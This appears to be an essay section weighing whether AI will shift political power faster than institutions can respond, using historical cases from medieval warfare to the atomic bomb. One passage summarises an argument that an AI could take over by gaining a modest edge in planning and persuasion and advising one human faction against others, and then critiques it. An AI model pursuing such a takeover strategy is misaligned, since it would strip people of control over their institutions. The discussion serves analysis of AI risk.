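# The speed of AI-driven change and the pace of past political adjustment

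## What is the claim that AI leaves politics too little time?

New technologies have repeatedly changed who holds political power. Industrialisation moved people into towns, changed their work and raised their living standards. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, credits it with easing the rise of mass politics and arguably of modern representative democracy. Each new kind of weapon, from metal arms to chemical weapons, shifted the balance of power more directly.

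Historians and economists usually describe the spread of factories, railways and electric power as slow. It took generations, and the people who lost by it had years to organise, vote, strike, move away or find new allies. Several writers now argue that people will not have that time with artificial intelligence (AI). They think the technology, especially the large language models that write text and computer code on request, could shift power within a few years or less, while parliaments, courts and treaties continue at their old pace.

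In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei heads one of those companies, Anthropic, so he sees the progress up close and also has a commercial interest in it. His contrast becomes a testable argument only once one specifies which speeds are being compared and what follows from the gap between them.

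### Four events, four dates

People who say that a technology "took" a certain number of years often treat four separate events as one. Somebody invents the technology. It spreads from its first users to general use, which is called diffusion. Power shifts, as one group gains the ability to do things to others or refuse them things. And institutions respond, perhaps by passing a law, signing a treaty or giving more people the vote.

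How long politics had to adjust to printing depends on the dates chosen. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the 1450s, and presses reached most large European towns over the next half-century. From 1517 the Reformation, which cheap printing helped spread, moved authority from the Catholic Church to princes and new churches. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) fairly describes printing as a case in which diffusion and governance took decades. But politics had a century to adjust if the count starts with Gutenberg, and 38 years if it starts with the Reformation, the first large shift in power. Even then, the settlement later broke down in the Thirty Years' War.

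The claim about AI concerns the 38 years, not the century. Adjustment time here runs from when a technology first shifts who holds power to when a political response settles or limits that shift.

The events above can happen in a different order. The United States held the atomic bomb alone from 1945 to 1949, so power shifted before any other country had the weapon. A response can also come early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, acknowledges that institutions can anticipate a risk and restrict a dangerous use before the harm becomes widespread.

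Power also doesn't necessarily shift when a technology is invented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI with broadly human-level abilities, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on past technological revolutions. Ding argues that the balance between great powers depended much more on which country built the institutional capacity to spread a technology through its whole economy than on which country pioneered it. If he is right, the release date of an impressive AI model is a poor guide to when power will shift.

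De facto power rests on force, money, numbers or organisation, whatever the law says, while de jure power is the power that laws and constitutions assign. Technologies mostly change de facto power. A new industrial town, for example, may be rich and populous and still have no representative in parliament. A political response then brings the two kinds of power closer together, either by giving newly powerful groups a legal share of power or by using the law to restrain them. In this argument, an institution is a rule or public body that assigns or limits power, such as a constitution, an election, a court, a regulator or a treaty. This definition excludes large companies, though people often call them institutions, because a company may be exactly what the institutions are failing to restrain.

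### The argument

With those terms in place, the claim has four premises:

1. Past technologies shifted power slowly, over decades or centuries.
2. That time helped the people who lost power to respond.
3. AI will shift power much faster.
4. Political response cannot speed up to match.

The conclusion is that AI will deprive the people it harms of a protection that people harmed by earlier changes had, and that this shift will become hard to reverse before anyone can limit it.

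The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If past shifts in power were often quick, AI takes away nothing that earlier generations could count on. If past shifts took decades but the extra time helped nobody, losing it does no harm. If AI shifts power over decades, politics still has time to adjust. If institutions speed up along with the technology, they can manage with less time. But a false premise would not make AI politically harmless. For example, evidence that earlier shifts were quick and ended badly would refute this argument but give a different reason to worry.

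"Too little" and "match" are comparisons between durations, and some simple arithmetic makes them more exact. Let S be the number of years before the new holders of power have made their position hard to undo. Let R be the adjustment time, the years that institutions take to respond. The response comes in time when R is smaller than S. Now suppose that a new technology divides S by a factor k, and that institutions manage to divide R by a factor r. The response still comes in time if

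R/r < S/k, that is, if r > k × R/S.

As an invented example, if S used to be 40 years and R 30, and the new technology works ten times as fast, institutions must respond more than 7.5 times as fast as before. Doubling their speed would be a remarkable reform but would still fall far short. Institutions may therefore improve and still fall behind, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point without figures. The past ratio of R to S matters as much as the speed of AI, though. If past responses usually arrived with decades to spare, politics could lose a lot of time and still cope. If they only just arrived, or arrived late, a much smaller acceleration would leave politics too little time.

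The first two premises are about the past, and historians can check them. The other two are forecasts, and the measured pace of AI and the political response so far offer only a partial check on them. Makrehchi proposes a test for the forecasts. If labour markets, education systems and law adapt within years, AI continues the old pattern, and if the change overwhelms them within months, AI breaks it. The test leaves out the case in which the law adapts within years but power has already moved by then.

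### Who argues it, and on what grounds

Ben Garfinkel gives the standard generalisation for the historical half of the claim in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), a chapter of the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance. He treats AI as an emerging general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity or the digital computer. He argues that such technologies typically transform economies, militaries and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way, because frictions and barriers slow the changes. He allows that AI might be an unusual case. If it ends up replacing human labour in most domains, the closest analogues would be the Neolithic Revolution (the move from foraging to farming) and the Industrial Revolution.

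This supports the premise that past shifts were slow, but it does not by itself show that slowness helped anyone. It also makes the premise that AI will be fast harder to defend, because a technology that behaves like electricity should spread like electricity. The stronger the evidence that past change was slow, the stronger the case a proponent needs that AI is an exception. Garfinkel's two analogues do not settle whether it is. Both changed human life exceptionally deeply, but both were slow (farming took thousands of years to spread).

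The claim that AI leaves politics too little time comes mostly from writers who expect AI to speed up research, including research on AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress within a decade. They argue that this is a problem for politics because people would still think, learn and talk at their old rate and many political institutions keep to fixed calendars, whereas if every historical process sped up by the same factor, the same events would simply happen sooner. They suggest imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 with all their inventions, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

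They also replay the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US-Soviet standoff over nuclear missiles, at ten times the speed. The crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The example is good evidence that haste worsens the choices of a few leaders. It is weaker evidence about a class or region that is losing its bargaining power and needs years to organise, which is the more usual situation in the history of technology.

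MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, and they recommend steps to take in advance, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries. They do not claim that politics is helpless, and their recommendations would make little sense if institutions could never act in time.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They list "institutional inertia" among its possible effects, meaning that regulatory capacity, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might lag behind. They add that rapid change might briefly make political elites much stronger in de facto terms, and that these elites could use the advantage to take control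 of institutions. This second possibility matters more to the argument because it explains how a short delay could have lasting effects. Those elites may already control the courts or legislature by the time the people who lose out are ready to appeal to them.

The economists offer this as a possibility, using "might" in both sentences of the passage. For the lag, they cite books by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord on risks to humanity's future, not measurements of how fast institutions work. Their own rough calculation also suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

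One version of the claim does not assume any such acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is a rule that depends on how much computation went into training a model. Even once passed, such a rule would fit an earlier state of the technology and may miss models it was meant to cover, because developers can now also improve a model by using more computation when it answers questions.

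Proponents of the claim disagree on how much faster AI has to be. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes one scenario among many in which a transformation on the scale of long-run history happens within a single human lifetime. That would be fast by the standard of the Neolithic but would still leave decades for politics, far more than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

These writers give the least direct support to the premise that time helped. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, comes close when it proposes that rapid change destabilises societies if institutions fail to adjust at the same speed. It uses late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany as illustrations rather than proof. Russia had war, repression and weak representation as well as rapid industrialisation, and Germany had an already vulnerable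 political order as well as mass unemployment, so neither case can isolate what more time would have done.

### The opposing views

Some critics expect AI to spread slowly, as other technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, introducing one of his talks, described the distinction between AI methods, applications and adoption as central to his argument. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, describes the sequence as invention, then products, then adoption, then changes to organisations, laws and norms, with each step depending on the ones before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, those who expect rapid diffusion respond that people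 are already adopting AI far faster than they adopted electricity.

Others reply that past change was often fast. Makrehchi calls the largest past disruptions "rapid but still governable". He uses "rapid" loosely, though, since his list includes both nuclear weapons and the invention of writing, which spread over centuries.

A third group thinks institutions can move fast when pressed, as governments do in wars and emergencies. Cunningham and colleagues themselves give this view some support, because they think political and social barriers, such as the local opposition that has stopped American data-centre projects, could halt a technically possible acceleration.

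The last objection is that speed is not the real problem. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, suggests that automation could make labour less valuable and so weaken elites' reasons for accepting democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* likewise asks whether advanced AI will undo the conditions under which modern democracies arose. If ordinary people were protected because rulers and employers needed their participation, rather than because they had years to adjust, a slow transition would not protect them either.

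## How long did earlier technologies take to change who held power?

Between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, guns, drilled infantry and new fortresses changed European warfare and helped kings and ministries gain power over nobles, towns and weaker neighbours. Historians have argued for seventy years over whether this took a few decades or three centuries, and the premise that past technologies shifted power slowly depends on such dates.

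### Guns, fortresses and the cost of war

Roberts (1956) argues in *The Military Revolution, 1560-1660* that warfare changed within a single century. In his account, Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, and Gustavus Adolphus, the king of Sweden, replaced huge squares of pikemen with thin lines of musketeers who fired in volleys. Soldiers needed long training to fight this way, and governments that had paid for it kept them on after the campaign ended, which created standing armies. Commanders could then plan larger campaigns with several armies at once, which required more men, taxes and officials.

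Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, agreed with Roberts that armies had grown enormously and that this had the social effects Roberts described, but rejected his starting date and cause. The Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and Spain's army in the Low Countries already numbered 86,000 when Maurice was six. Parker traced the growth from 1530 to 1710, then widened the span to 1500–1800 in a 1988 book. According to *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, Jeremy Black would give more weight to the century after 1660. These historians disagree partly because they are dating different consequences. Roberts was explaining drill and the standing army, while Parker, in his book, was explaining how Europeans came to rule over a third of the world's land by 1800.

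In Parker's chronology, armies were slow to grow for reasons that had little to do with weapons. After Swiss pikemen beat Charles the Rash of Burgundy in the 1470s, any government could equip an effective soldier for little more than a week of his wages. Yet armies did not grow much until the 1530s, more than fifty years later, and then they stopped growing until the 1580s. Governments lacked the money and officials to support larger armies, and the ovens to feed them, since 50,000 men on the march eat about 50,000 loaves a day.

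Armies grew in the 1530s because of a new kind of fortress. Cannon could knock down tall medieval walls, so engineers in Italy designed low, thick earthworks with projecting bastions, which historians call the *trace italienne*. Besiegers now needed a vast number of men to surround a town and starve it out, and had to keep them together for longer. Wars turned into strings of sieges that *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes as lasting years, often without a clear result.

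Prices were rising too. In 1596 the Spanish secretary of war estimated that the same number of soldiers cost three times as much as under the king's father. No government could pay for a long war out of current taxes, so rulers borrowed. Spain spent up to ten years' revenue in advance and still left troops unpaid for months or years, and they regularly mutinied. The Dutch Republic always paid its lenders on time, and in an emergency it could raise a million florins in two days at 3 per cent. Its war with Spain cost 13 million florins a year in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s, but its troops did not mutiny.

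England copied Dutch finance after William of Orange took the throne in 1689. Parliament guaranteed the government's loans, so Britain could keep 90,000 men fighting overseas for years. Parker concludes that larger armies increased the authority of the state, partly at the citizens' expense. In England they also strengthened Parliament, because lenders wanted its guarantee. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The English had recent reason to insist on this, since Oliver Cromwell had dissolved Parliament by force in 1653. According to Parker, Cromwell and the Ottoman janissaries were the only soldiers in Europe in this period to take power from their civilian employers.

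### Several short revolutions

Rogers (1993) argues in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* that a single revolution lasting centuries is a contradiction, because a revolution reverses a state of affairs within one human lifetime at most. He counts several military revolutions between 1300 and 1800, with quieter periods in between. He calls this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from biology for long stability broken by short bursts of change.

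One burst of change came when common foot soldiers learned to beat mounted knights. In the mid-thirteenth century, a knight's horses, armour and weapons cost about £32, over ten years' wages for a foot archer. A bowman of the early fifteenth century could equip himself well for £1 6s 8d. Flemish townsmen beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302, though swampy ground helped them. At Crécy in 1346, the English relied on archers and dismounted men-at-arms to defeat a French army about three times as large as theirs.

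In some places political change came quickly. The Flemish guilds gained political power from the Battle of Courtrai in 1302 onwards. English bowmen proved their worth in battle from 1332, and the first record of the Commons meeting apart from the Lords dates from 1341. In 1351 Parliament, which already controlled direct taxes, gained control of indirect taxes too. Rogers does not claim a simple link between archery and the Commons' gains. English kings needed the commoners' money as much as their archery, and the need for money alone might have given the Commons much of what they won.

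Cannon took about a century to start deciding sieges. They appear in a manuscript of 1326, and the English fired them at Berwick in 1333. For most of the next hundred years they wrecked houses inside besieged towns, but hunger still decided the outcome. Then, between about 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of the largest guns from little more than the width of the ball to at least three times that width. Powder-makers learned to dry gunpowder in grains, which burned faster, and iron became cheaper. The French port of Harfleur held out against an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to French guns after seventeen days in 1449.

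Central governments could afford such artillery, but their subjects and smaller neighbours generally could not. Regional lords who had been safe behind their walls could no longer defy the king. Each conquered province paid taxes that bought more guns, and Rogers cites an estimate that real tax revenue per head in Western Europe doubled between 1450 and 1500. The attackers' advantage lasted about a century, until the new fortresses spread in the 1520s to 1540s. Brittany and Burgundy did not regain their independence, even though the fortresses gave defenders back their advantage in sieges.

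A lord in Aquitaine in 1400 would have known about cannon for two generations and had little reason to fear them. By 1453 the French king had used them to take the whole province. Cannon had developed slowly for a century, with almost no warning that they were about to become effective, so lords had closer to 25 years than 125 to respond.

### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Armies grew again in the nineteenth century, which *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) attributes to the railway. In its data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, the average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have run out of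 food.

France made the first large military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. In 443 yearly observations of great powers at war, armies after 1859 were about two million men larger on average than earlier ones. The share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher, more than double the eighteenth-century level. The same test shows no rise after 1789, although many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution.

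Much else changed around 1859, so the three political scientists also compared countries by the length of their railway track. Countries with more track fielded larger armies. The pattern mostly holds when they leave out both world wars, though it weakens for the share of people mobilised. Governments expecting war might have laid track for that reason, which would reverse cause and effect. Onorato and his co-authors answer that such governments tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised systems then built fewer new lines. They also point out that between 1813 and 1917 Britain's army grew by 1,231 per cent, while its navy, which did not use railways to move men to battle, grew by a little over 150 per cent. They don't claim that any of this is definitive proof.

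The evidence is weaker for the next step, from large armies to concessions. An army of millions needs conscripts from every class, and most great powers let wealthier men buy exemptions until after railways had arrived. Austria ended the practice in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874, though Prussia had done so in 1813. People who fight may then expect the same rights as everyone else, and several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. But Onorato and colleagues test the opposite direction, whether political rights help states to raise armies. They find that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people but not larger armies.

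The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni propose that elites who needed the population to fight in mass armies began to provide public goods and take less for themselves, according to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They date the mass army to the late eighteenth century, about seventy years before the jump that Onorato and colleagues measure. France also gave all men the vote in 1848, before any railway war, so the army can't be the whole explanation there.

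### Print and radio

Printing, like gunnery, existed long before it changed who ruled, and the end of the adjustment is harder to date than its start. The 38 years from the Reformation to the Peace of Augsburg measure the adjustment only for Lutheran princes. Augsburg left out Calvinists, who did not gain legal recognition in the Empire until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. In France, the Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited rights in 1598, but Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. The length of the adjustment therefore depends on which group is considered, and for French Protestants it arguably failed.

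Radio affected politics much sooner. Regular commercial broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and in Germany in 1923. David Strömberg's *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004) found that American counties where more households owned a radio received more money from a New Deal relief programme of the 1930s, after allowing for unemployment, poverty and other differences. His explanation is that politicians have more to gain from helping voters who will hear about it. Households that could afford a radio might have had more political influence anyway, so he also used features of the landscape that affect reception. The shift in power was modest, a larger share of public money, but it happened within about fifteen years of the first broadcasts.

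In Germany, control of the state was at stake. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses near-random differences in which areas could receive radio to separate the effect of broadcasts from that of local politics. While the democratic government broadcast news favourable to itself, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed the effect during the campaign for the 5 March election. According to an earlier draft by the same five economists, radio held down the Nazi vote from 1930, and the new broadcasts cancelled the whole effect in one month.

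Radio had worked against Hitler until he became chancellor, so this does not mean it put him in office, but it does show that whoever ran the government could turn a medium to the opposite use within weeks. West Germany's constitution guaranteed the freedom of broadcasting in 1949, only after the country had lost a war. In the United States, the Radio Act of 1927 already required stations that gave airtime to one candidate to offer rivals the same opportunity, six years before the relief programme that Strömberg studied.

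### Electricity in war

Electricity, including radio, spread slowly through armed forces. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares it with the submarine, a narrower invention that navies adopted over the same years. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, rather than the death rays that newspapers and engineers of the time expected. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radio sets by 1900, but Britain still had only a patchy global network by 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. By contrast, the first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913.

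Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which needed a small group of skilled people, but fell far behind in military electrification, which needed a whole industry of engineers and suppliers. When war cut off its imports, it could not make the equipment itself. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans knew the Russian marching orders in detail because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their signals. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

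Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general purpose technology tends to reinforce the existing military balance when the strongest armies also have the strongest civilian industry. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, and think forecasts of a military transformation within ten to twenty years are too early. They acknowledge that their argument rests on a single historical case, and it holds only to the extent that AI spreads the way electricity did.

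### How much the dates matter

The table gives four dates for each case and the adjustment time calculated from them. The last column shows that time recalculated with another date that a historian could reasonably defend.

| Technology | First use | Wide use | Visible shift of power | Settled response | Adjustment time | With another date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archers and massed infantry, England | Late 1200s | 1340s | 1332, victories of English bowmen | 1351, Parliament controls indirect taxes | 19 years | 49 years, from Courtrai in 1302 |
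| Siege cannon | 1326 | 1380s | About 1430 | About 1530, new fortresses | About 100 years | About 200 years, from first use |
| Large standing armies, England | 1400s, in Italy | 1600s | 1653, Cromwell takes power | 1689, Parliament controls the army | 36 years | 129 years, from Roberts's start in 1560 |
| Printing, German lands | 1450s | About 1500 | 1517, Reformation | 1555, Augsburg | 38 years | 131 years, to Westphalia in 1648 |
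| Railways and mass armies | 1825 | 1850s | 1859, first large use in war | 1918, wider voting rights in Britain and Germany | 59 years | 4 years, from the outbreak of war in 1914 |
| Electricity in war | 1870s | 1914 | 1914, Tannenberg | None aimed at electricity | No end date | 8 years, if the 1922 treaty limiting battleships counts |
| Radio, Germany | 1923 | Early 1930s | 1933 | 1949, constitution | 16 years | 19 years, from 1930 |
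| Radio, United States | 1920 | 1930s | 1933, relief spending | 1927, Radio Act | Response came 6 years early | 7 years, from first use |

The railway row varies most. The change took 59 years if counted from when generals first relied on trains, but four if counted from when governments called up millions of men. Neither starting point is wrong, so people can make past change look slow by starting with the invention or fast by starting with the crisis.

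One pattern holds even if the dates are changed within reason. The wait between first use and a visible shift of power was usually long, at about a century for cannon, sixty years for printing, and three or four decades for railways and electricity. Radio took ten to thirteen years. These cases don't establish a steady acceleration, because electricity is younger than the railway and took at least as long, and the table's eight technologies were chosen for their importance. Once the shift started, it took far less time than the wait before it. French kings needed about a quarter of a century to turn working siege guns into control of the disputed provinces, and the Nazis needed five weeks to turn German radio to their own use.

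The premise that power shifted slowly is mostly true of the time between a technology's invention and its effect on power, but much less true of the effect itself. Cannon give rough values for the previous section's arithmetic. If the French crown's gains were hard to undo by 1453, then S was about 23 years. R was about 100 years, even if a new kind of wall counts as a response, so at the fifteenth century's pace of change the response took roughly four times too long.

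## Which shifts in the balance of power took only a few years?

Some conquests took far less time than the roughly 25 years that French kings needed with their siege guns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, surrendered in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 and occupied his capital, Cuzco, a year later. Such cases look like strong evidence against the premise that past technologies shifted power slowly.

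### The conquistadors and their critics

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, adds a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed with about 500 men and 13 horses to attack an empire of several million people. Pizarro had 168 soldiers, and Albuquerque usually had about a thousand. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' weapons were better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, that they knew little about the places they attacked, and that the conquerors' own sides fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

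Kokotajlo guesses that experience made up the difference. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century, so they had practised this kind of war while their opponents had not. Cortés and Pizarro each took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him for months. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 trained local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and left. He concludes that an AI could take over with a modest lead in software, planning and persuasion, perhaps by advising one human faction against the others.

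He wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, as he explains in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, and then set out to read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two conquests. After readers objected, he restricted his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the restriction after reading three long histories.

The objection was that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519–20, according to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002). *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts the deaths at a fifth to a third of the population. The new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, was among the dead. Smallpox probably reached the Andes before Pizarro did. The Inca emperor died in an epidemic, and Pizarro arrived just as two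 of the emperor's sons were finishing a civil war over the throne.

Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had ruled through the emperor and fled the city. He adds that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that no epidemic helped Albuquerque. Even the higher death toll would have left some 17 million people facing about a thousand Spaniards, which partly supports him. But these counts leave out the damage an epidemic does to harvests, families and chains of command. Kokotajlo also accepts that disease may have helped the Spaniards dominate their former allies later. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlán fell, killed a further 7 to 17 million people. Disease may therefore be a better explanation for how long Spanish rule lasted than for how quickly the city fell.

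A more damaging reply is that few of the conquerors were Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besiegers. Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, give roughly the same share. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the Aztecs' language, and many were subjects of the empire. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of the local warriors went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

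Kokotajlo accepts that the invaders needed allies and treats winning them as part of their skill. But Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that Restall has come to dislike the term "native allies", because many local leaders forged the alliances themselves. Dyck's essay reviews eight books, most of which move away from the heroic story told by William Prescott, whose nineteenth-century history Kokotajlo chose. Dyck thinks the question of how a few Spaniards beat huge empires is itself misleading.

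Restall also dates the conquest differently, from 1517 to 1547, because campaigns continued for 26 years after the siege. When the last Aztec emperor surrendered, there were about a thousand Spaniards in the country, and two city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were in the best position to take over. In Peru, Manco Inca helped the Spaniards occupy Cuzco, then turned on them and founded a smaller Inca state at Vilcabamba. The Spaniards did not capture it until 1572, forty years after their invasion, as *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* recounts. In Mexico, then, a large local army with a few foreigners brought down an empire in two years, but the foreigners took decades to gain control of what was left.

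### Why Asia was harder

Kokotajlo probably understates the gap in weapons in the Americas, where cannon, handguns and steel blades were all unfamiliar. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) call the contest there "deeply unequal". They think Pizarro's 168 men could never have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India, where people had used firearms since at least the 1490s. The Mughals had conquered northern India quickly. Their founder, Babur, beat the sultan of Delhi in a single morning in 1526, using cannon and matchlock guns alongside his cavalry. But firearms were common in the region's armies within about a decade, so the advantage they gave did not last long.

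Albuquerque's successes had similar limits. Kokotajlo says he completed his plan by 1513, but *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Goa to 1510, Malacca to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515, with a failed attack on Aden in 1513. The Portuguese had ships strong enough to carry heavy guns, while most Asian states had no navy, but this advantage disappeared away from the water. In 1547, near Broach in Gujarat, a Portuguese governor stopped chasing a retreating army when he realised it was luring his men away from their boats.

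Portugal's rivals also armed themselves. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that the kingdoms around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled cannon bearing Portugal's royal coat of arms. De Jesus finds setbacks from the 1520s onwards, so the Portuguese had a clear lead for perhaps twenty years. The political scientist Jason Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*, arguing that military innovation mattered little anywhere before industrialisation. He thinks Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong states.

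### The partition of Africa

Industry shifted the balance of power between Europe and Africa. Europeans had traded on Africa's coasts for four centuries but ruled little of the interior, where malaria killed many newcomers. In 1854 a British expedition up the Niger showed that a daily dose of quinine could keep Europeans alive there. Steamers carried them up the rivers, and from the 1860s they had fast-loading breech rifles. In 1884 Hiram Maxim invented a machine gun that reloaded itself. European governments held about a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent.

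The partition of Africa took a generation, but individual states often fell in weeks. In 1893 a private firm, the British South Africa Company, sent several hundred men with Maxim guns against the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe and occupied its capital in about a month. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed roughly 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. Europeans also relied heavily on African recruits and on treaties with local rulers, much as Cortés had relied on his Tlaxcalan allies.

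Ethiopia shows how much depended on who could buy the weapons. Emperor Menelik II had imported tens of thousands of modern rifles, some from Italy, and destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy conquered the country forty years later but held it for only five.

The conquerors reached a settlement quickly, agreeing rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which had no African delegates. The people they conquered waited about 75 years for a settlement, if one counts to 1960, when seventeen African countries became independent. According to a StrategyPage review, Sharman argues in a later book that Europe's near-total domination lasted barely a century.

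### Japan after 1868

The Japanese also faced better-armed foreigners, but they reorganised their country before anyone conquered it. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and by 1858 the government had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Officials had already learned from Britain's defeat of China in 1842 how much a war might harm Japan. Two south-western domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western rifles and ships, and in 1868 they and their allies overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, which had ruled for more than 250 years.

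The new rulers governed in the name of the emperor Meiji. They abolished the domains in 1871, ordered universal schooling in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and stopped paying the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, in 1876. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled the next year, and the new conscript army beat them in about eight months. A constitution followed in 1889. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan, but Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

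Europeans and Americans had already spent decades developing steamships, railways and rifles, so the Japanese could buy them finished and hire foreigners to teach their use. Japan also had working local administrations and many literate people, which made central reforms easier to carry out. The government had fifteen years of warning between the arrival of the first American ships and the revolution. Of these cases, Japan offers the best evidence that the weaker side can reform its institutions faster when it must, although the samurai lost their privileges within a decade and had little say in it.

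### France in 1940 and the atomic bomb

Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. German weapons were not generally better. France and its allies had at least as many tanks, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But the Germans grouped their tanks into divisions with radios, motorised infantry and air support, and sent them through the Ardennes forest, where the French defences were weak. Within ten days they had reached the Channel and cut off the best Allied armies.

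By 1940 both sides had known about tanks since their first use in battle in 1916, but the Germans had a better way of using them. On 10 July the French parliament voted to give Marshal Pétain full powers. Allied armies ended the German occupation in 1944, and in 1946 voters approved a new constitution, which lasted twelve years.

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. It developed the bomb under wartime mobilisation, at a cost of about $2 billion. About three weeks after the test, it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. Japan announced its surrender within days, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan on 8 August.

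The United States gained less from its four-year nuclear monopoly than one might expect. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe anyway. American officials proposed international control of atomic energy that year, and the Soviet government refused. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested their own bomb in August 1949. A treaty banned most nuclear tests in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty legally recognised five nuclear powers in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

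### Fast attempts that failed

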